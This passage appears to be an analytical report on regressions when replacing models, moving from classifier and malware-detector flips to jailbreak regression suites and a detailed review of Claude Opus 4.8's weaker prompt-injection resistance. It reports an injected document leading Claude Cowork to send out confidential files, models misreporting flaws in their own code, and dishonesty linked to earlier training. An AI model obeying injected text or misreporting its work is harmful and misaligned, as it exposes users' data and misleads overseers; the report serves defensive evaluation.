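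An AI agent that reads untrusted content differs from the researchers' typical business in several ways. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the model. A successful attack can send money or private files to a stranger, so cₐ may be far higher than the cost of a failed task. The stylised model keeps p fixed, but p is likely to rise if the agent becomes easier to attack or more worth attacking. The researchers had already classified attacks that manipulate a model's input without inside knowledge of the model as realistic.

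Other differences favour their conclusion. In the stylised model, attacks always succeed against the ordinary classifier, but in the email example 97% of single attempts against the candidate fail. If every attack on the candidate succeeded and none on the production model did, the break-even rate at $500 per successful attack would be about 1 in 3,000 tasks instead of 16 in 1,000. Companies can also reduce cₐ for either model by limiting what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve payments.

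The recommendation probably still holds for an agent that mostly reads its own company's documents, or one that can do little damage. It is much less convincing for an agent that reads email from strangers and can also send messages or spend money. Raff and colleagues ask whether a company should pay to build a robust model, but a company deciding whether to replace a more robust production model already has one and pays nothing extra to build it. By keeping that model longer, the company gives up only the candidate's additional utility.

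## Updating a classifier: better averages, new failures

The decision rules so far compare two models by their average scores. A candidate can have a better average than the production model and still fail on inputs that the production model handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls such an input a negative flip. A positive flip is an input that the production model got wrong and the candidate gets right. The table shows two candidates tested on the same ten inputs.

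| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Candidate A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 8 |
| Candidate B | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |

Both candidates raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. Candidate A corrects input 8 and changes nothing else. Candidate B corrects three inputs but gets inputs 1 and 2 wrong, so its negative flip rate is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. (Some researchers divide by the seven inputs that the production model got right, which gives 29%.) In general,

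candidate's accuracy = production model's accuracy + positive flip rate − negative flip rate

so a change in accuracy gives only the difference between the two flip rates, and either rate could be large.

Flips are common even between models of equal quality. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5% whichever copy replaces the other. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced errors but still produced a negative flip rate of about 3%.

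### Inputs that lose their robustness

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. A robust negative flip is an input that the production model labels correctly under every alteration within the limit ε, but that an attacker can alter within the same limit to fool the candidate:

robust negative flip rate = (number of inputs i for which the production model is right for every x′ within ε of xᵢ and the candidate is wrong for at least one) ÷ n

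Testers have to search for attacks on each model separately, because an alteration that fools the candidate may be one they never tried on the production model.

Angioni and colleagues tested seven classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant models. The classifiers sort small photographs into ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and searched for effective changes with AutoPGD, a program that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the model's error. The team ran AutoPGD for 50 rounds on each of 2,000 test images, then compared all 42 possible pairs of old and new models.

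In the 21 pairs where the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the images were robust negative flips. The table shows four of these pairs and numbers the models from least robust (1) to most robust (7). The last column follows from the flip equation above, which also holds for robust accuracy.

| Replacement | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Images that lost robustness | Images that gained it |
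|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 by model 5 | 58.45% | 59.35% | 6.30% | 7.20% |
| Model 4 by model 5 | 59.10% | 59.35% | 5.45% | 5.70% |
| Model 5 by model 7 | 59.35% | 63.30% | 4.95% | 8.90% |
| Model 1 by model 7 | 55.85% | 63.30% | 3.25% | 10.70% |

The 0.9-point improvement in the first row is the net result of 126 images becoming vulnerable and 144 becoming safe. Even with the large improvement in the last row, 65 images became vulnerable.

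These figures depend on how well AutoPGD searched for attacks. If it missed a successful attack on the old model, an image could count as a flip although it was never safe, and if it missed one on the new model, a real flip would go uncounted. Different research groups built the seven models, so they aren't successive versions of one product, and the most robust dates from 2019, earlier than several of the models it replaces in these comparisons. A company that fine-tunes its own production model might well see fewer flips, but it would be surprising if it saw none, because two training runs of the same network already disagree about so many ordinary images.

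### Training the candidate to keep old successes

Yan and colleagues proposed reducing ordinary negative flips during training, an aim they called positive-congruent training. Their main method penalises the new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. Write f(x) for the new model's raw scores for each category, f_old(x) for the old model's, y for the correct label and L for the usual training loss. The new model minimises the sum, over all training images, of

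L(y, f(x)) + [α + β × 1(old model is right on x)] × ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

where 1(…) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, an image that the old model labelled correctly gets six times the weight of one that it got wrong. When the team retrained a small network, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. In an upgrade to a larger network, flips fell from 4.89% to 2.92%, at the cost of about 0.7 of the 4.4 points by which the upgrade would otherwise have reduced the error rate. Averaging 16 separately trained networks on each side of an update worked better still, but it multiplies the cost of running the model.

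Angioni and colleagues found that this method can severely weaken a robust model's resistance to attack. In the worst case, applying it to an update reduced ordinary errors from 12.89% to 5.35% and ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12%, but raised the share of images that an attacker could get misclassified from 40.65% to 84.05%. A team that monitored only accuracy and ordinary flips would have considered this update an improvement. The resistance probably fell because the method trains only on unaltered images, so nothing in the loss preserves the model's resistance to altered ones.

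Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the more robust model that is due to replace the old one.
2. For each training image x, search within the limit for an altered image x′ that makes the loss below as large as possible.
3. Adjust the copy's weights to reduce the loss on x′.
4. Go through the training images 12 times in this way.

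The loss for one image is

γ × L(y, f(x′)) + α × ½‖f(x′) − f_new(x′)‖² + β × 1(old model is right on x′) × ½‖f(x′) − f_old(x′)‖²

with γ = 1 − α − β. Here f is the copy in training and f_new is the replacement as it was before the extra training. The first term pushes the copy towards the correct answer under attack. The second keeps it close to the replacement, so that it doesn't lose the improvements that were the reason for updating. The third pulls it towards the old model, but only on altered images that the old model withstands. The team tried four settings of α and β and chose the one with the fewest flips of both kinds on separate images.

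They tested the method on ten of the updates that improved both accuracy and robustness, choosing those with the largest number of robust negative flips. The table shows average changes, in percentage points, compared with simply swapping the models. The middle row shows results for a version of the earlier method that trains on attacked images.

| Method | Ordinary error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robust negative flips |
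|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| The same, on attacked images | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The new method did much less harm than the alternatives, and it improved ordinary accuracy while lowering average robustness by only 0.29 points. But it barely reduced robust negative flips, the problem it was designed for. Their rate fell from about 4.9% by 0.18 points, or fewer than 4 images out of 2,000, and it rose in three of the ten updates. The team didn't test extra training without the two penalties, so it's also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the penalties.

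Angioni and colleagues also prove that adding a limit on flips doesn't stop a learning algorithm from approaching the best model that satisfies the limit as its training data grows. This is reassuring about the general approach, but a model trained on a realistic amount of data may still have many flips.

### Malware detectors

Flips matter more for a malware detector than for a photo album because attackers look for them. A company can't simply avoid them by leaving its detector alone, because detectors can perform much worse on newer programs. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs from 2019 to 2022. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. The best detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and that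 of MalConv, a well-known neural network, from 0.99 to 0.52.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often updating a detector makes it miss malware it used to catch. The study used 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019 and updated its detectors with each new three months of data. When a small neural network was trained only on the new apps, an average of 3.17% of malware from past and current periods went from caught to missed at each update. Retraining on all the accumulated data reduced this to 1.16%, but antivirus companies receive so many files that full retraining is often impractical. For a simpler linear detector, the figure was as high as 6.44% with one updating method. These were ordinary negative flips, since nobody had altered the apps to evade detection, but an attacker could exploit them by sending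 out old malware again.

Suppose an update loses 3% of existing detections, and a criminal has 50 old malicious apps that the production model catches. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one app now gets through is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. The true figure is probably lower, since related apps tend to be caught or missed together. The criminal can try all 50 with almost no effort, without knowing which will work. A spammer could do much the same with a folder of blocked messages.

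However, the detectors in this study already missed about one malicious app in six, so a criminal who can write new malware can evade them without relying on negative flips. Negative flips matter most when attackers reuse old malware. Ghiani and colleagues think this is common on Android, where a few malware families dominate for years and keep producing variants. They accept that developers may do better to focus on new threats where malware quickly becomes obsolete.

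Reducing the loss of old detections, called negative flips, can also reduce the share of malware caught. Adding positive-congruent training to one updating method cut negative flips from 3.40% to 1.19%, while the share of all malware caught fell only from 83.9% to 83.1%. The team also tested each detector on current and later periods in a second collection of apps. The same change cut negative flips there from 2.14% to 0.79%, but the share of malware caught fell from 70.6% to 62.0%. The detector became more consistent partly because it caught less malware to begin with. Someone choosing a detector only by its negative flips would pick this one, and most users would be worse off.

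A commercial antivirus product also has protections around the model. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: a blocklist of known byte patterns, then a model that examines the file without running it, then a model that observes the program running in isolation. If the blocklist recognises an old file, it doesn't matter that the updated model would have missed it. But blocklists often fail when an attacker changes the file slightly, so the product relies on the models to catch variants. The paper also reports that training the later models only on files that pass the earlier layers takes less computing but makes the whole system easier to evade.

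A new classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will detect malware altered to evade it. *EXE-Bench* attacked six of its 30 detectors directly, querying each up to 500 times per file and adding or overwriting bytes without breaking the program. It tested the other 24 only on files altered in attacks on other detectors. The robustness score is the share of altered malware still detected, averaged over alterations of increasing size. Among the six, a network called BBDnn had an F1 score of 0.97 and a robustness score of 0.79, while NGramConv had an F1 score of 0.98 and a robustness score of 0.06. A company that replaced BBDnn with NGramConv would gain 0.01 in F1 score and lose nearly all its resistance to these attacks.

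### Language models flip too

The image results are several years old, but studies from 2026 find the same pattern in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small models with downloadable weights. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model correctly chose the blue whale, but its more accurate successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older models each solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

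One remedy is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new model is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried to identify these requests from signs such as the new model's confidence, but no single sign worked best across tasks and updates. They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test with 164 problems. The old model gets some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, which cancels much of the benefit.

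Flips also depend on how a customer uses the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with a more detailed one. A model's developer therefore can't measure flips for its customers, and each customer has to rerun its own cases.

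### Re-testing old attacks

Software developers rerun a set of tests, called a regression suite, on every new version to check that old faults haven't returned. OpenAI does the same with jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it re-tested jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods to make sure that they all "remain covered", according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also ran new attacks on the model with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

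On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out negative flips, which are requests that Sol refused and Astra didn't. Sol could have refused all of the 8.5% that Astra failed to refuse, or none of them. Re-testing attack by attack can settle this. Neither announcement gives the number of old jailbreaks in the suite or the results for them, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the check was.

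A suite of this kind is good at catching when a known attack works again, which matters because anyone can copy an old jailbreak without the skill to invent one. If developers have already fixed every attack in the suite, the production model passes every test and the candidate cannot do better. The suite then works like the Pareto rule applied to one attack at a time, and it can't measure whether the candidate is more robust overall.

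The developers have to decide what counts as a failure. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors on the same harm tests. A test suite that required refusals would count many of these changes as regressions. But *JailMeter* (2026), which re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, notes that a model can seem to comply without providing what the attacker wanted, so it's better to judge whether the answer contains usable harmful content.

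Chance also affects the results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting for how random the output is). For 32% of the prompts, the outcome changed at least once. Suppose an old jailbreak works 10% of the time against both the production model and the candidate. If testers run it once on each, there is a 9% chance that it fails on the production model and succeeds on the candidate, which looks like a negative flip although nothing has changed. A single run on the candidate would miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 35% of the time.

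Developers may also train the candidate on the attacks in the suite. This makes passing the suite less informative, but perhaps not by much. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreak resistance, trained two older models on a well-known set of harmful requests. Attack success fell by 27.9% on that set and by 26.1% on a new one, so the training generalized beyond the original requests. On the original set, attacks still succeeded against the trained models 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models.

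The most serious limitation, as with any fixed test, is that attackers can adapt. A regression suite covers attacks that testers have already seen, but a robust negative flip may appear only when someone searches for attacks on the new model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that attacks built from fixed templates almost never worked on either model, but adaptive ones sometimes did. The study also tested a later update, Fable 5.1, with two of its kinds of attack, and 8.19% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5. Fixed templates that almost never work would be a poor way to detect such a change.

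Testers can learn more from old attacks by using each one as the starting point for a new search against both models. They should also keep attacks that failed, because a candidate can be vulnerable to attacks that the production model has always resisted, and a suite made only of past successes leaves those out.

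## Claude Opus 4.8: released with weaker resistance to prompt injection

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.7, at the same price. According to its *System Card* (2026), the new model beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests and was more honest about its own work. But it was "somewhat less robust" in several agentic contexts, including against prompt injection. Anthropic added that its safeguards close this gap in practice.

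Outsiders can check both statements because the company published attack success rates for the production model and the candidate on several kinds of agent, with and without safeguards. The rates clearly support the admission, but they support the reassurance only for some kinds of agent.

### What improved

The table shows some of the capability results.

| Test | Task | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
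| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing problems in real software | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working from a command line | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across many apps | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer through its screen | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| USAMO 2026 | Olympiad mathematics proofs | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.2% | 93.6% |

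The company Artificial Analysis also compared models on professional work such as slides and spreadsheets, using blind pairwise judgements. Its ratings imply that judges would prefer Opus 4.8's work to Opus 4.7's about 69% of the time. Opus 4.8 improved by only 0.6 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, the area where its resistance to attack fell most.

The gains in honesty were large. Anthropic's launch announcement said that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. In *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, Heloir Yan (2026) highlights a test in which the model must trace a value through misleading code. Opus 4.7 gave the wrong answer 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did. These gains are also safety improvements, because an agent that misreports its work can harm a user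 on any task, even without an attacker.

### The prompt-injection tests

Anthropic reported five tests. The two tables below show the four with published figures. Both models can write out their reasoning before acting, a setting called thinking, which was on for the results in the first table. "Alone" means the model without safeguards. The safeguards include probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity to spot injected instructions.

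With thinking:

| Test | Attempts | 4.7 alone | 4.8 alone | 4.7 with safeguards | 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | 100 | 6.0% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Coding | 1 | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Coding | 200 | 60.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | 1 | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Browser use | 1 | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
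| Browser use | 10 | 78.3% | 62.8% | 12.4% | 3.9% |

Without thinking:

| Test | Attempts | 4.7 alone | 4.8 alone | 4.7 with safeguards | 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | 100 | 4.8% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Coding | 1 | 10.43% | 17.44% | 1.76% | 4.11% |
| Coding | 200 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Computer use | 1 | 0.39% | 6.21% | 0.50% | 3.75% |
| Computer use | 200 | 21.4% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 64.3% |
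| Browser use | 1 | 41.1% | 17.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Browser use | 10 | 74.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark is a fixed set of attacks on tool-using agents across 19 scenarios. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked against several models. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in both settings, but this is weak evidence on its own because Anthropic's recent models have largely saturated the benchmark, and the company warns that measurements at such low attack success rates are noisy. Anthropic reports only one set of figures for this test, apparently for the models alone.

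The fifth test was a one-week bug bounty, also run with Gray Swan, in which expert attackers competed for prizes. It had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browser use. The attackers could adapt to each model's responses but didn't know which model they were attacking. The Claude models ran with thinking and without the protections that Anthropic's products add. Anthropic charted the success rates and said that Opus 4.8's robustness fell between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model.

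The bounty is probably the fairest of the five comparisons. People searched for attacks on each model directly, under the same conditions, and couldn't go easier on one because of its name. The result makes the regression hard to dismiss as a product of old attacks or an automated attacker's peculiarities.

Anthropic tested attacks on coding with Shade, Gray Swan's automated adaptive attacker. The standard version found no successful attacks on the company's latest models, so Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger one against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. They did not train it against Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8, so the test has no obvious bias between them. With thinking on, a single attempt was three times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. After 200 attempts, though, the attacker had broken 23 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 24 against Opus 4.7.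 Without safeguards, then, switching to Opus 4.8 considerably increased a user's risk from an occasional attack but hardly changed the risk from a very persistent attacker.

Shade also attacked the models in computer use, where an agent works through a graphical interface. Resistance fell much more here. Without safeguards, single attempts succeeded about 16 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as a middle ground between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which is accurate for single attempts. But after 200 attempts with thinking on and safeguards off, the attacker had succeeded in 50.0% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 42.9% against Sonnet 4.6, so Opus 4.8 was roughly as vulnerable as Sonnet 4.6.

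In browser use, by contrast, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in every row of both tables. But professional attackers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on the other models. As the first section explained, a test built from the production model's own failures favours any candidate to replace it.

That bias may not explain the whole improvement. The same attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on, more often than against Opus 4.7, so they could transfer to another model without becoming less effective. Opus 4.8 does seem to withstand many attacks that Opus 4.7 didn't. The test can't show how many new attacks a team would have found by working on Opus 4.8 for as long as it had worked on Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that the attack set may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

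### The disputed 57%

Critics of the release have focused on computer use. They say that with safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 14.3% against Opus 4.7. However, the technology news site VentureBeat reports 57.1% for an older model, Opus 4.6.

The system cards for the two models show that both are right. This table gives the results with thinking and safeguards on. The last column gives the 200-attempt rates as numbers of test cases.

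| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 57.1% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.61% | 14.3% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.11% | 57.1% | 8 of 14 |

The matching rates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 are less of a coincidence than they look, because a rate measured over 14 cases can take only 15 values. Single attempts succeeded about twice as often against Opus 4.6, so the two models were not equally easy to attack. Comparisons across system cards also need care because the safeguards may have changed between releases, although Anthropic said in the Opus 4.6 card that all its future computer-use reporting would use the same stronger attacker.

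The sequence suggests that Opus 4.7 made a large gain in resistance to prompt injection and that Opus 4.8 lost much of it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* lists this resistance among the areas where Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6. In computer use, a customer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 would have seen resistance improve somewhat, while one who moved from Opus 4.7 would have seen it fall sharply.

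With only 14 cases, the critics' fourfold increase is a rough estimate. If the cases were independent, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance about one time in 20, and in one of the eight cases only one of 200 attempts succeeded. The direction isn't in much doubt, though, because the single-attempt rates differ by a factor of eight and the results without thinking show the same pattern.

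The test is also harsher than ordinary use. Anthropic noted in the earlier card that the attacker had been optimised against Claude, that the agent could always encounter the injection, and that real success rates would probably be lower. This is a good reason not to read 57.1% as the risk to a typical user, but it applies equally to Opus 4.7, so it doesn't explain why the newer model did worse.

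### Whether the safeguards closed the gap

The answer depends partly on whether Opus 4.7 is measured with or without safeguards. In coding with thinking on, 2.09% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with safeguards, close to the 2.34% that succeeded against Opus 4.7 without them, so on that comparison the gap has closed. But Anthropic's products already had safeguards before Opus 4.8 was released, just as the email company in the worked example could have put its filter on either model. With safeguards on both models, attacks succeeded nearly five times as often against Opus 4.8 (2.09%) as against Opus 4.7 (0.43%).

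The safeguards widened the relative difference between the two models in coding. They stopped 82% of the single attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.7, but only 70% of those against Opus 4.8. But the absolute difference shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 1.7, and this is the figure that matters for expected damage if attacks are equally common. Anthropic calls the result "a slight regression" in the section on coding, which is more candid than the claim in its summary that safeguards close the gap.

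The safeguards helped much less in computer use. They reduced the success rate of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect at 200 attempts. On the published test, Opus 4.8 with safeguards was still far easier to attack than Opus 4.7 without them, so the safeguards did not close the gap between the models for this kind of agent.

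Browser use is the one area where the claim holds. With thinking and safeguards on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 4.2% against Opus 4.7. These attacks were also developed against the older model, but the safeguards cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by about 98%, and that reduction doesn't depend on a comparison with Opus 4.7. Nobody in this test searched for attacks that would get past Opus 4.8 and its safeguards together, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often.

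Anthropic published no results with safeguards for tool use or the bug bounty. Its general claim is therefore based on three kinds of agent, and the evidence supports the claim for only one of them.

### Malicious users and false alarms

Two other tests measured whether the models refused harmful requests from the user, rather than instructions hidden in a document. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests, up from 91.15% for Opus 4.7, while its success rate on permitted requests stayed at about 92%. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the results depend heavily on the version of the test. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 refused 89.42% of malicious requests and succeeded on 99.82% of permitted ones in an updated version. Opus 4.8's refusal rate therefore differed by 5.66 percentage points between the two versions,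 more than its 3.93-point gain over Opus 4.7.

In computer use, refusals of malicious tasks fell from 89.29% for Opus 4.7 to 81.70% for Opus 4.8. Out of 224 attempts, the number not refused rose from 24 to 41. Anthropic attributes most of the fall to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without examining its purpose. For example, it was more likely to treat a request to collect public data as a routine technical job.

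Opus 4.8 also mistook harmless text for an injection less often and disrupted fewer legitimate tasks. Anthropic argues that this makes the model a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. The argument is reasonable in principle, because an agent that stops whenever a web page contains an imperative sentence isn't much use. But the company gives no false-positive rate for either model in its prompt-injection results, so outsiders can't tell how much convenience users gained in exchange for the extra successful attacks.

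Anthropic had been more specific about a similar tradeoff in February. When it replaced the browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 0.26% to 0.77% (from 1 to 3 out of 389), but Anthropic reported 15 times fewer false positives in production traffic. With those numbers, a reader can weigh the tradeoff and would probably accept it. Equivalent numbers for Opus 4.8 would have made its release much easier to assess.

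### Why resistance may have fallen

The system card's discussion of a different test, Vending-Bench 2, contains a likely clue. The test, from the testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email and set prices, and its score is the final bank balance. Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the maximum effort setting and $7,971 at the high setting. Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at maximum and $5,787 at high.

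Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. It later found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct when Opus 4.8 ran a simulated business. But the model was easier to scam than Opus 4.7 and got worse deals from other agents.

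In this one test, the final balance was 73% lower at maximum effort and 27% lower at high effort. Oddly, Opus 4.8 earned less when it put in more effort, whereas Opus 4.7 earned more. The exact percentages may be partly due to luck, because a simulated year contains thousands of decisions and an early mistake can affect all the later ones.

Anthropic's explanation covers only business performance and scams, but some commentators infer that removing the training also weakened resistance to prompt injection. This is plausible because a supplier's fraudulent email and a web page with hidden instructions are both attempts by a stranger to manipulate the agent through text. A model that learned to distrust the first may have learned to distrust the second. Both weaknesses also appeared in the same release.

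There are reasons to doubt this. A scammer makes the agent a bad offer, while a prompt injection attacker tries to pass off an instruction as the user's own. A model could be good at spotting one and poor at spotting the other. If the removed training had given Opus 4.7 a general defence against strangers' text, one might also expect browser results to have worsened, although the origin of those attacks makes it hard to tell.

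Another possibility is that Opus 4.8 became less suspicious in general. It raised fewer false alarms over harmless text. It also started more malicious tasks without questioning them, in a test that involved no scammers or hidden instructions. A less suspicious model would probably miss more injections too. The removed training could have caused this change, alone or with other factors. To find out, Anthropic would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they received that training and run the same attacks on both, and it has reported no such experiment.

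Greater capability alone probably doesn't explain Opus 4.8's weaker resistance. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to a small number of organisations, was more capable overall, but Shade failed to break it in any of the 40 scenarios in the same coding test with thinking on.

If the commentators are right, Anthropic gave up some robustness for honesty, and the rise in coding and mathematics scores accompanied this trade but did not cause it. The trade could be sensible, because dishonesty can do harm every time someone uses the model, while weak resistance to injection does harm only when someone attacks it. Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore the business skills without the misconduct.

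### Users of the products and developers using the model directly

Heloir Yan argues that the model regressed and that the software around it compensated. On this view, people who use Claude through Anthropic's own products are as safe as before, but developers who build on the model themselves are not. Someone browsing with the Claude in Chrome extension always has the safeguards in place, so the relevant attack success rate for them is 0.5%, or zero with thinking turned off, rather than the 31.5% measured without safeguards.

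But Heloir Yan also repeats Anthropic's statement that the probes restore the system to Opus 4.7's level of resistance, which the coding and computer-use results contradict. Users of those products had more protection than the model alone offers, but less than they would have had with Opus 4.7.

Developers can also call the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Heloir Yan and a VentureBeat article comparing AI companies' disclosures about prompt injection both state that these calls don't include the product safeguards, but neither cites Anthropic documentation for this. The system card is consistent with their claim, since Anthropic says there that it runs probes by default in most of its agentic products but doesn't say the same about the API. A developer would be wise to assume that the figures for the model alone apply, and to follow VentureBeat's advice to have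 the supplier confirm in writing which figures cover a particular integration.

Weaker resistance may not matter much for an agent that reads only its own company's files. For one that reads incoming email or web pages, Heloir Yan recommends limiting what a successful injection can do by running the agent in an isolated environment, giving it as few credentials as possible, and letting it send data only to approved addresses. These measures work with any model and don't depend on recognising the attack.

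They can fail too. According to VentureBeat's earlier article, researchers at the security company PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, shortly after its launch. They hid an injection in a document that looked like helpful instructions for the agent. When a user connected Cowork to a folder containing the document, the agent sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own API address, which the isolated environment allowed. A list of approved addresses doesn't protect data if an attacker can collect it from one of them. The attack worked with Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model.

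### Whether the release was justified

Anthropic did not state a maximum attack success rate for this release or how much loss of resistance it would accept. Its safety policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, calls for a new risk analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, but not when its resistance to prompt injection falls. The company seems to have judged overall that the gains in capability, honesty and convenience outweighed the loss of resistance, which its safeguards had partly offset.

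The formal rules would have led to different decisions for different agents. With thinking and safeguards on, and a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point per attempt, browser use would pass, but coding would fail with a loss of 1.66 points and computer use with a loss of 4.5. If the margin were two points, coding would also pass, but computer use would still fail.

The break-even calculation from the worked example points the same way. Suppose again that a completed task is worth $2 and a successful attack costs $500. For coding, the gain on SWE-bench Pro was 4.9 points, so

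a* = (2 × 0.049) ÷ (500 × 0.0166) ≈ 0.012

or about 12 attacks per 1,000 tasks. For computer use, the gain on OSWorld-Verified was 0.6 points:

a* = (2 × 0.006) ÷ (500 × 0.045) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 attack in 1,900 tasks. These dollar values are invented, and benchmark tasks differ from the work that customers bring. If real attackers are only a tenth as successful as Shade, the break-even rate for computer use rises to about 1 in 190. But under the same assumptions the rate for coding rises tenfold as well, so coding can still tolerate roughly 22 times as many attacks.

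On this evidence, releasing Opus 4.8 was easy to defend for browser use and for coding agents that rarely encounter hostile text. It was hard to defend for computer use, where the published scores show a very small gain in ability and a large loss of resistance to prompt injection. A company deciding separately for each kind of agent could have moved most of its products to Opus 4.8 and kept Opus 4.7 for computer use.

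Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the results behind this criticism. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a prompt-injection score for only one kind of agent with its latest release, and Google had published none. If Anthropic had reported only its browser results, Opus 4.8 would have looked like an improvement.

### Opus 5

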